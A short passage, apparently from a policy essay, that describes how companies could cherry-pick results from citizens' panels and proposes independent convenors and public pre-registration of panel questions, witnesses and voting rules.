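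A company could run several panels and publish only the result it liked. Suppose 60 percent of the public would support a limit on pleading after hearing the evidence. A randomly drawn panel of 40 would still fail to produce a majority for the limit about 13 percent of the time, so a company that secretly ran five panels would have roughly an even chance of getting at least one such result. Choosing friendly witnesses would improve its odds further.

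A law that gives panels a formal role should name an independent regulator, or a university under contract to one, as the convenor. Companies could still run their own panels, but these should count towards a duty to adopt a panel's rule or explain why not only if they were announced in advance, with the question, witnesses and voting rule on a public register. The company would then have to publish every result, including those it disliked.
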